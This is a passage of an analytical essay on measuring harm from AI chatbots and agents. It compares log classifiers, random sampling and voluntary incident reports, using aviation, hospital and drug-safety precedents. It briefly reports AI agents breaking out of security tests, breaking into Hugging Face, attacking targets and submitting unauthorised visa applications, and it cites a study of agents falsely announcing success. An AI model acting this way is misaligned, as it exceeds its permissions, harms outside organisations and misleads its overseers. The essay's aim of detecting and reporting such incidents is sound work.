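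According to the appendix, Claude will also find a fault every time if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing". The descriptions of groups tend to be exaggerated too. Ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, so a group's size doesn't reliably measure how common a problem is. Anthropic recommends classifiers for estimating prevalence and open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains.

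These faults are hard to spot because the privacy rules prevent the researchers from reading the conversations. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused the model to answer incorrectly. An analyst who could read even a few hundred of the transcripts would catch many of these faults.

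Other companies use similar methods. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) ran language-model classifiers on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and reported only totals covering more than 200 users. OpenAI regularly publishes measurements of consumer use under the name Signals. *Urania* (2025) offers a version of the clustering method with mathematical privacy guarantees, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

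Most of this work measures what people do with chatbots, and few rates of harm have been published. Companies' choices about what to study and release explain this more than the limits of the method do. Still, the public evidence that log analysis can measure harm comes from very few examples, and OpenAI's three estimates are the most important.

### Flight recorders

Airlines have searched their flight records for decades. Recorders on a modern airliner store its speed, height, engine power and many other measurements throughout the flight. Afterwards, software compares the data with limits set by the airline, such as the highest acceptable speed at a certain height above the runway. It flags every flight outside the limits, and an analyst checks whether the flight really broke a limit or a sensor was faulty.

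An airline knows how many flights it operated, so it can calculate the rate of fast approaches at each airport and see whether new training reduces it. The rate includes approaches where the crew noticed nothing unusual. A pilot who lands safely after a slightly fast approach has little reason to report it to NASA, but a hundred such approaches at one airport may reveal a badly designed procedure.

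This precedent supports log analysis more for measurement than for explanation, because in many American programmes a designated pilot, often from the union, can contact the crew and ask why an approach was fast.

### Hospital records against voluntary reports

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have used both record searches and voluntary reports to study the same patients. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) randomly sampled 795 adults who had been patients at one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had well-developed safety programmes, so their reporting systems should have been better than average.

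The trigger tool is a procedure for searching a patient's chart for clues, called triggers, that something went wrong. A trigger might be an abnormal laboratory result, a sudden order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. Nurses and pharmacists look for triggers first and, when they find one, read further to see whether the patient was harmed. A doctor then reviews their conclusion. A dose of an antidote is a good reason to look at the preceding hours, though it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

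The study compared this with each hospital's voluntary reports and with the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. Together, the three methods found 393 events.

| Severity of harm | Trigger tool | Automated code search | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, prolonged the stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
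| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for 1% of the events. At one hospital, a separate team led by doctors reviewed everything known about the patients, which gave a better standard for comparison. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered at least one adverse event, and the reporting system identified none.

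This makes report counts a poor measure of harm, and the table makes it hard to argue that the important cases get reported. Staff reported none of the deaths or the cases that needed life-saving treatment. They reported two of the 11 permanent harms and none of the 227 that only needed treatment, which is some evidence that they favour serious harms, but the numbers are too small to settle this.

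The study is stronger evidence for using records than for automating their analysis, because the successful method depended on trained people reading charts. The only fully automated method in the table, the code search, identified 5.8% of affected patients at the hospital with the detailed review. A broader automated search, using many more codes, identified 46.6% but wrongly flagged about one in ten unaffected patients.

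Advocates of AI log analysis can reasonably answer that a language model reading a whole transcript is more like a nurse reading a chart than like a search of discharge codes, but the hospital study can't confirm this. A hospital chart also records what happened to the patient next, which is information a chat log usually lacks about its user.

The study also counted only physical injury. A report about a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time would have been useful to the hospital but would not have added to the totals. The three columns add up to exactly 393, so either the methods found no events in common or the researchers credited each event to a single method. If there was no overlap, the chart reviewers missed the four reported events.

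### Acting before the harm is complete

Classen later argued for automating the trigger tool. In PSNet's *In Conversation With…David C. Classen, MD, MS* (2012), he says hospital staff fail to report incidents mostly because they are busy, though some also fear punishment. Software could check every patient while they are still in hospital, instead of leaving reviewers to sample old charts.

For example, if test results show that a patient's dose of blood thinners is too high, a doctor who gets an alert can change it before the patient bleeds. At LDS Hospital in Utah, which had about 600 beds, pharmacists needed around three hours a day to review every drug trigger. Some triggers, such as orders for an antidote to opioids, worked well from the start. The team had to refine others that gave too many false alarms, including a doubling of a common measure of kidney function. Classen says the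 hospital prevented 70% of adverse drug events in one study, compared with earlier estimates that 30% to 40% were preventable.

Classen thought software would probably not remove the need for human review "in our lifetimes". He considered it an open question whether voluntary reports were still useful for learning, and accepted that they might help build a culture in which staff speak up. He objected to spending large sums on systems that detect less than a tenth of the harm.

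Chatbot providers already try to intervene quickly. OpenAI, for example, notifies parents about some worrying conversations that their children have with ChatGPT. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts about those discussions. The test doesn't show whether the classifier missed the conversations or a later step failed.

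Human review is another bottleneck. At three billion messages a day, OpenAI's 0.05% would be 1.5 million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts every day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material. So software can label a conversation "within hours", but it may take longer for somebody to help the person who wrote it.

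### Text and consequences

One objection to analyzing logs is that they contain text, whereas harms mostly happen outside the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues concede this and list it among the limitations that better engineering won't remove, since Clio can't observe what people do after a conversation.

To address this, they propose combining log analysis with user surveys, interviews and studies of real-world effects. OpenAI and researchers at MIT have already done something similar. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users as part of a study of emotional well-being.

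In a survey, researchers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for users to file reports, so they know how many people they approached and can include users with no complaint. They can also ask about sleep or loneliness without requiring anyone to blame the chatbot, then compare the answers of heavy and light users. This reduces the problem of salience but doesn't remove it, because a tenant who still believes bad advice about a lease won't report a problem. Heavy users may also differ from light users in ways unrelated to the chatbot.

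Chat logs may also contain indirect signs of harm, like those reviewers look for in medical charts when they use the trigger tool. A chart reviewer often can't see the moment of a drug overdose, but can see that a doctor ordered the antidote. Similarly, a chatbot user may come back to say that the advice didn't work, ask how to recover files after running a suggested command, or start asking about penalties for a late tax return. An analyst could search for these follow-ups and then read the earlier conversation. The method would find only people who returned to the same service and mentioned the result, so it would give a minimum rather than a full count, but that minimum could still be far larger than the number of people who would fill in a form.

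The objection is weaker for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving advice. When an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website, the submissions were part of its run. A provider can search logs for such actions directly, without waiting for an official to notice a problem. The log would still not show what the official did with the applications, or whether anyone's genuine application took longer as a result.

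## The case for reports as a way to pick out unusual cases

A log can show exactly how a model came to submit 20 visa applications, but only if somebody has a reason to open it. People who hold the middle position would use logs to count events, and reports to give analysts that reason by directing them to the few events worth close study.

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gave the dose for the wrong medicine. An analyst finds the transcript and sees that the brand name is used for different drugs in two countries. The analyst writes a definition of the mistake, uses a classifier to search the logs for it, and finds 300 more cases. If nobody had thought to look for this mistake, the pharmacist's report was essential. A second report of the same mistake would add very little.

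The AI Incident Database calls such repeats "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. This lets editors focus on new events. They needed a rule like this because, two years after the database launched, the review queue had a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents.

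### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of this position is that reports are useful only for picking out unusual cases, so an analyst who has found the transcript can discard the report. The weak version is that this is the main use of reports when there are far too many interactions to study, though some reports also contain information that isn't in any log.

Whether the strong or the weak version is right affects how a reporting form should be designed. If the strong version is right, a button that marks a conversation for review is enough, and asking people to write an account wastes their time. If the weak version is right, the form should have room for that account and a way to contact the person who wrote it.

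The strong version is most plausible for AI agents, whose logs contain the actions they took. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents file incident reports themselves. An agent would presumably write its report from much the same information as its log, so the report would mostly serve to point to the log. But the paper warns that companies monitoring an agent may not see the later effects of its actions. It also calls for filters that select informative reports and prevent a flood of spurious ones, which is close to the weak version.

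The strong version is hard to defend for chatbots, because an analyst who threw away a user's report of a tax penalty would lose the only evidence that the chatbot's advice caused harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the discovery of harms that nobody has defined among the benefits of reporting. This benefit doesn't support one version over the other, because a report could reveal a new kind of failure merely by pointing to the right transcript.

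The weak version is harder to test. Testing it would require counting how many of the changes prompted by reports depended on something only the reporter knew. No such count seems to exist for AI.

### What four designs do with a report

The middle position is easier to find in designs for reporting systems than in explicit arguments for it. The designs differ most in what happens after a report arrives.

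*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes requiring organisations to report certain incidents and letting professionals and the public report others voluntarily. "Hybrid" refers to this mixture of reporters, not to a combination of reports and logs. Reports would go to an independent outside body and follow a standard classification. An independent board would investigate the root cause of significant incidents and recommend safety measures, much as accident boards do in transport.

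Dixon and Frase's proposal amounts to triage followed by close study, with very little on counting. They recommend only that governments explore automated data collection, mainly for technical and contextual details of incidents. They also leave out complaints that customers send directly to a company. This omission matters for chatbots, because the company can match a customer's complaint to a transcript more easily than anyone else can.

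*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a paper by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim for the 2026 AAAI conference, sets out seven dimensions on which such systems vary, including the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report. These two are connected when reports are used to pick out unusual cases. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still use the narrative, but an AI provider that receives an anonymous complaint with no account or conversation attached may be unable to find the relevant log.

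FLARE-AI deals mainly with delivering reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a flaw in one company's model often exists in other companies' models too, so a conscientious researcher might have to fill in a dozen forms to report it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already recommended a central office to route reports to everyone affected, and FLARE-AI is a working demonstration of that routing.

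The reporter doesn't have to know whether the problem counts as a "flaw", a "vulnerability" or an "incident", because the answers to the first questions decide which form appears. Six fields are required, and the reporter can fill in up to 30, but the form shows only those that fit the case. If the report concerns child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the material. At the end, the system preselects developers, security bodies and incident databases that the report may concern, and the reporter chooses which of them should get it. The system also produces a machine-readable copy of the report.

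FLARE-AI sorts reports by the reporter's answers but doesn't investigate them or look up logs, so each recipient has to do its own triage. This may not matter much for a repeatable flaw, but for a single event that nobody can reproduce, the developer would need the original record. Sending one report to twelve organisations saves the reporter time, but twelve teams then have to read it.

When FLARE-AI came out on July 1, 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues were still building the connections to the rest.

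The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the design closest to the middle position, because it requires the logs as well as the report. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, drafted it after AI agents broke out of security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report certain near misses, as well as any incident in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no authorisation.

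Members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation wouldn't exempt an event from reporting: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, notify customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would get a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would be public within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days.

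Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's ASRS, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The flight recorder comparison fits accident investigation better than ASRS, where most reports go unverified. SAFE would ask for considerably more evidence than NASA does.

SAFE would also use that evidence more ambitiously. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes reviews that cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring and the people operating it. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and could publish reusable tests and detection rules. A detection rule is perhaps the most useful result of an unusual case, because every member could run it on its own logs to check whether the case was in fact unusual.

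Something like this may already have happened without SAFE. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Ten days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. A reader commenting on Accascina's CircleID article wrote that Anthropic hadn't been examining its logs until OpenAI's disclosure. This is weak evidence, though the timing is consistent with it. If the comment is right, one company's disclosure led another to find several incidents in records it already had.

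SAFE doesn't appear to have started operating. The Open Secure AI Alliance's undated home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a request for comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the SAFE draft, so SAFE would have no right to the logs of the companies whose incidents prompted it.

The draft also offers members no legal protection for what they disclose. Pilots get limited immunity for reporting, whereas SAFE relies on the existing habit in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats. Accascina objects mainly that the exchange lacks a neutral public body like NASA, and that its lessons might stay among members. The article suggests keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. Public lessons would matter a good deal to a small developer using a freely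 downloadable model, who may have the same fault but not be a member of the alliance.

### Three million reports a year in England

England's health service already receives far more reports than any national team could read closely. Its Learn from Patient Safety Events service replaced the system that recorded the 1.7 million incidents Macrae discussed. Anyone, including patients, can submit records, though hospital staff submit most of them.

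NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) lists 804,069 incidents for those three months, and its *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* lists 805,057 for the same months a year earlier. At that pace, the service receives about 3.2 million reports a year, roughly 30 times as many as ASRS.

The table covers the 739,846 incidents for which staff graded the physical harm. It leaves out 64,223 that probably involved no patient. The daily figures assume 63 working days in the quarter.

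| Worst physical harm | Incidents | Share | Per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 64.0% | 7,500 |
| Low | 223,409 | 30.2% | 3,500 |
| Moderate | 35,221 | 4.8% | 560 |
| Severe | 3,611 | 0.5% | 57 |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 0.6% | 65 |

If reading a report took five minutes, reading all 804,069 would occupy about 140 people full time. Reading only the severe and fatal ones would occupy one or two. NHS England says the grades can be used to "triage" incidents, locally and nationally, so that staff look at the most serious first. It doesn't say how many reports national staff read. An undated guide from Vale of York CCG, a former local health body, describes a national team that issues urgent alerts and shares data with programmes working on more common problems. Hospitals and other providers can also use their own reports, so a report that no national analyst reads may still get attention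 where it was written.

Sorting by severity puts the 697,000 reports of low or no harm at the back of the queue. Many are probably routine, but they would also include any near misses, because the grade depends on how the event ended, which is partly luck. If a nurse catches a tenfold overdose before the patient gets it, the correct grade is "no harm", although the same mistake might kill the next patient.

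Severe cases aren't necessarily unusual. Among the safety problems that already have national programmes, staff most often recorded pressure ulcers, falls and self-harm. A fatal fall deserves investigation, but a national analyst may learn less from it than from a harmless fault in new prescribing software. An aviation analyst at ASRS can choose a report because the hazard looks unfamiliar, even if the flight landed safely.

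One partial remedy would be to read a random sample of the reports at the back. If analysts read 500 a quarter, they would have a better than 99% chance of seeing a problem that appeared in one report in a hundred. For a problem in one report in 100,000, or about seven reports a quarter, the chance would be only 0.5%. Analysts therefore need another way to find rare problems, and software that sorts reports by their content might provide one.

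Severity would be even harder to use for chatbot reports, because many of the most worrying cases involve psychological harm. NHS England collects grades of psychological harm but leaves them out of its statistics, because it has little confidence in how people are using the new scale. If health workers can't yet grade it consistently, an upset chatbot user probably can't either.

The English figures support using something other than reports to count incidents. General hospitals recorded from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, and NHS England warns that a high rate may reflect openness more than danger. Only 573 of 6,235 general practices recorded any incidents, and their 1,554 incidents made up about one in 500 of the national total. Better sorting of reports cannot pick out cases that the other practices never sent in.

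### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Logs and reports had both contained warnings for years, so the accident is a good test of whether combining them would have helped.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) presented to Congress the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The helicopter in the collision was following a charted route down the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

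These were the available measures of close encounters. They cover different periods between 2018 and 2025.

| Source | What it recorded | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated risk system | Aeroplane and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Radar-based data | Aeroplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Radar-based data | Aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 |
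| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend, within ten nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 1.5 |

GPB reported 15,214 encounters in 944,179 commercial operations over the 39 months used for the first row, or about one for every 62 operations. In 85 of those encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

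There were far fewer narratives, but in them pilots and controllers described more than two aircraft coming close. They reported crowded airspace, radio problems, helicopters above their recommended altitude, and the difficulty of having one controller handle both helicopters and aeroplanes. Investigators later found the same problems. After the accident, Good Morning America reported that one airline captain had told ASRS the airport was "probably the most dangerous airport in the United States".

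One reason the data didn't lead to action is that the FAA hadn't used its radar-based data, which showed how close the aircraft came, to track close encounters. It also had no standard definition of "too close". Without one, a monthly figure of 390 could look like normal traffic at a busy airport.

The automated risk system produced 874 individual alerts around the airport for people to review between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none as a near collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, but a close encounter could be within the rules, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots who said they could see an aeroplane keep clear of it by eye. The reviewers didn't normally search the voluntary reports. An account from a frightened crew might have changed how they judged an encounter that looked compliant on a screen.

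Controllers at the airport used the reports to identify dangerous spots, including the place where the aircraft eventually collided, but their proposals were not carried out. After a helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route, and did so again in later years. Members recalled that senior management never explained why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" were for movement on the ground.

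This case is strong evidence against the view that better triage is enough. People had already identified the right place and suggested a remedy, but they lacked the authority to change the route. The NTSB included the failure to act on recommendations in the accident's probable cause, along with the failure to regularly review the route and the available data.

Still, this case supports the weak version of the middle position fairly well. A reviewer who compared the pilots' accounts with the encounter data would have known where the danger was, how often aircraft came close and some of the reasons. That might have made the controllers' proposal harder to dismiss. The case gives less support to the strong version, because a reviewer couldn't tell from position data alone how a controller's workload or a blocked radio message contributed.

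The case also shows a danger in looking only for unusual events. Close encounters at the airport were routine, as was the controllers' habit of finding ways to "make it work". An analyst looking for novelty could reasonably have set aside the tenth report about a helicopter as a repeat of the first nine. When reports repeat, somebody should at least check the count in the logs.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Other airports may have had similar encounters and reports without a collision, and nobody knows how many false alarms a combined review would have raised. But after the accident, the FAA used encounter data to examine helicopter routes elsewhere and found hazards that needed attention.

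Information about encounters also didn't reach some of the people who could have used it. The airline reviewed its pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's data on how close other aircraft came. The army didn't routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data and had no pilot reports of near collisions in the area. 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once, according to NTSB (2026) slides for the board's meeting on the accident. Helicopter operators largely didn't know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

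## How many harms each method would catch

Pilots near Washington reported very few of the close encounters that the automated system recorded. The two totals don't show whether few of those encounters worried the crews or worried crews seldom filed a report. A chatbot provider would have the same problem with far larger numbers. Invented harms are useful because the true number of cases is known, so anyone can compare it with what each method finds.

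### Expected reports

Let N be the number of conversations in a week, p the prevalence of a harm, and r its reporting rate. The provider should then expect this many reports a week:

reports = N × p × r

Suppose N is a billion. Harm A is rare and obvious. In one conversation in 10 million, the chatbot gives someone a command that wipes their hard drive, and one victim in 100 reports it. That makes 100 cases and one report a week.

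Harm B is common and hard to notice. The chatbot gets a tenant's notice period slightly wrong in one conversation in 1,000, and one victim in 100,000 reports it. That makes a million cases and ten reports. B is 10,000 times as common as A, but it produces only ten times as many reports.

An average of one report a week is enough to learn of harm A fairly soon. The chance of receiving at least one is 63% in any given week and 98% over four weeks. Ten reports a week are enough to learn of B too, if somebody reads them, but they don't reliably show whether B is becoming more or less common. Chance alone would often move the count to seven or thirteen. If an update made B a fifth more common, 200,000 more people a week would get the wrong notice period, but the provider would expect only two more reports.

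A newspaper story could have a much larger effect. If it made B's victims ten times as likely to complain, the provider would get 100 reports with no increase in harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes the same objection to raw counts from AI incident databases, because those counts depend on how much a system is used, how often it causes harm and how willing people are to report it.

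A harm can still produce reports when the reporting rate is low, as long as the rate is above zero. If only one in 1,000 of A's victims complained, the first report would take ten weeks on average. B has so many victims that it would still produce a report every ten weeks if one in 10 million complained. But if no tenant can tell that the answer was wrong, r is zero, and no number of cases will produce a report.

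People also report harms that the chatbot didn't cause. Suppose one harmless conversation in 100 million leads someone to blame the chatbot for a hard drive that failed on its own. That adds ten mistaken reports a week to the one real report of harm A. An analyst could still review all eleven in a morning, but couldn't review everything a classifier would flag in that time.

### Flags and false alarms

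A classifier's results depend on its sensitivity, s, and its false-positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags. It flags N × s × p real cases and N × f × (1 − p) harmless conversations. The share of flags that are real is therefore:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Give each harm its own classifier, with s at 90% and f at 0.1%.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
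|---|---|---|
| Cases per week | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected real reports | 1 | 10 |
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 900,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
| Precision | 0.009% | 47% |

For harm B, the classifier is far better than waiting for complaints. About half of its 1.9 million flags are wrong, but it finds 900,000 cases, compared with ten from reports.

For harm A, this method flags 90 real cases along with a million false ones. Checking every flagged transcript at one minute each would take about 420 people working full time. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch ten more real cases but would not reduce the number of false flags.

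The false-positive rate makes much more difference.

| False-positive rate f | Precision for harm A | Precision for harm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 flag in 111,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 flag in 11,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 flag in 1,100 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1 flag in 112 | 99% |

For half the flags to be right, f must be roughly s × p. That sounds achievable for harm B, at nine in 10,000, but not for harm A, at nine in 100 million.

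The harms that providers measure fall between these two. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, one in 12 of the example classifier's flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The example may well be too generous to classifiers. At a given prevalence, the share of flags that are correct depends on the ratio of s to f, and the classifier in the example is 900 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on finding bad citations in papers. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms, which implies that it was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, and checking a citation isn't the same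 task as recognising a dangerous command. Still, a provider should measure this ratio on its own traffic before it relies on the flags.

### A second, stricter check

A provider could first give a million raw flags to a slower model with a longer definition, since it wouldn't normally send that many to human reviewers. Anthropic worked in stages like this when it narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review by Claude.

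Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones. Harm A then has 81 real cases among about 10,000 flags, which four reviewers could read in a week. For harm B, the second check leaves 810,000 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of nearly 99%.

Log analysis does much better here than the first table suggests. Two checks and four reviewers would find 81 cases of harm A a week, while users would report one, so low prevalence alone doesn't rule out log analysis. But somebody must already have defined harm A, and the second check has to make different mistakes from the first.

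The second condition matters because some conversations would fool almost any classifier, such as a novelist's scene in which a character wipes a hard drive. If a tenth of the million false flags were like that and passed both checks, about 109,000 would remain, enough work for 45 reviewers instead of four.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of detecting AI agents that announce success on a task they have failed. Scores from a small program trained on features of each run and from a language model acting as judge had a correlation of 0.41, and each method caught failures that the other missed. That difference is moderately encouraging, but some of the agreement presumably comes from both being right, so the correlation doesn't show how often they make the same mistake.

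When each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the small program caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If the same program searched for a fault that occurred in one run in 1,000, only about one flag in 75 would be correct.

### A random sample

If the provider only needs to know how common a harm is, it can have people carefully read a random sample of conversations instead of trying to find every case. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases of harm B, enough to estimate its prevalence to within about 20%.

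Random sampling is useless for harm A, because the same 100,000 conversations would contain an expected 0.01 cases. Reviewers would have to read the entire week's traffic to collect 100 cases. If they sampled from the first classifier's flags instead, 100,000 transcripts would contain about nine cases. They would also need to search the unflagged conversations, since the classifier misses one in ten cases.

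Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has sampled its content every day for more than a year to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it keeps the cost down. Existing safety software gives each post a risk score, and Pinterest samples higher-scoring posts more often. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection then counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate still describes the whole site. In three policy areas, this sample contained six to eleven times as many violations as one drawn only by number of views.

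A language model labels the sampled posts, which brings the false-positive rate back. Dobi and colleagues use harm B's numbers to illustrate the danger: with a prevalence of 0.1% and an f of 0.1%, roughly half the apparent violations are mistakes. A provider that knows s and f can correct for this. If g is the share of the sample that the model flags:

p = (g − f) / (s − f)

For harm B, g would be 0.1899%, and the formula gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the true f is 0.12% but the provider still believes it is 0.1%, the estimate rises from 1 million cases to 1.22 million, which is wrong but still usable.

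The estimate for harm A is much more sensitive to error. Suppose the classifier has labelled the whole week's traffic, and f is really 0.1001% instead of 0.1%. The formula then gives about 1,200 cases instead of 100. Even if f were known exactly, the number of false flags would vary by about 1,000 from week to week by chance, so harm A could double without visibly changing the total number of flags.

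Pinterest has human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample to see whether s and f have changed. Its staff also look at the posts behind a sudden increase before trusting it, because labelling mistakes tend to inflate the estimate for a rare violation.

Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with the user reports that its staff confirmed. One reason, according to Dobi and colleagues, is that some users seek out the forbidden content and don't want to report it. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't use them to calculate a reporting rate.

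### Reports without a denominator

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* notes that databases of drug reports contain no information about people who took a medicine without harm. Analysts therefore can't calculate the rate of harm from these reports alone, so they check whether a drug and a reaction appear together in reports more often than expected.

The usual introduction to the method is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a given reaction with the same share for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested it on British reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

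For AI, a model version, a product or a feature such as memory could take the place of the drug, and a type of harm could take the place of the reaction. Suppose a provider has received 10,000 reports, including 1,000 about its newest model.

| | Reports of wrong medicine doses | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |

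PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Wrong doses make up 3% of the reports about the newest model and 1% of the reports about the others, so the PRR is 3. If the model made no difference, the provider would expect 12 of the 120 dose reports to concern the newest one, but 30 do.

Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 30. Among 15 newly marketed drugs, these rules picked out 481 combinations of drug and reaction. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, another 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. Finding so many known side effects is a good sign that the method works, but it left only about 80 possible new ones.

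The ratio is useful because a general change in reporting cancels out. If the newest model's users were twice as likely to complain about everything, a and b would both double and the PRR would stay at 3. The change would not cancel out if a television programme had told them specifically about wrong doses. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, calls the result a signal of "disproportionate reporting", a sensible term because it doesn't imply that the drug caused anything.

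The comparison can also hide a real problem. Suppose the newest model kept crashing and drew 4,000 extra complaints about that. Dose reports would fall to 0.6% of its total, and the PRR would fall from 3 to 0.6, although just as many people had received a wrong dose. The comparison could also produce a false signal if doctors preferred the newest model, because it would attract more dose reports merely by answering more questions about doses. Such a signal would resemble the 13% that Evans and colleagues attributed to the underlying disease.

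For harm B, the worst case would be every model getting notice periods wrong equally often. The PRR would then be 1, and the method would miss a mistake affecting a million people a week, because it detects only differences between products.

AI providers can improve on this because they know how much their systems are used. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of reports with its share of users to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. The same calculation works for model versions. The newest model accounts for 30 of the 120 dose reports, or 25%. If it handled 10% of conversations, reports about it would be 2.5 times as common as expected.

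To estimate harm from reports, the provider has to assume something about r. If the newest model receives at most 25% more reports per actual wrong dose than the average model, its true rate of wrong doses is at least 2.5 / 1.25, or twice the average. The provider can argue about the 25% or try to measure it, and a critic can see how much the result depends on it. If the newest model's users were 2.5 times as likely to report a wrong dose, its true rate would be no higher than average.

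Dai and colleagues update their test as each report arrives. They tried it on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, not chatbots. Earlier work had already identified groups at greater risk in both datasets, and the test found the same groups using a fraction of the original data.

### Cases that both methods missed

If a provider has both reports and flags, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases neither caught. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

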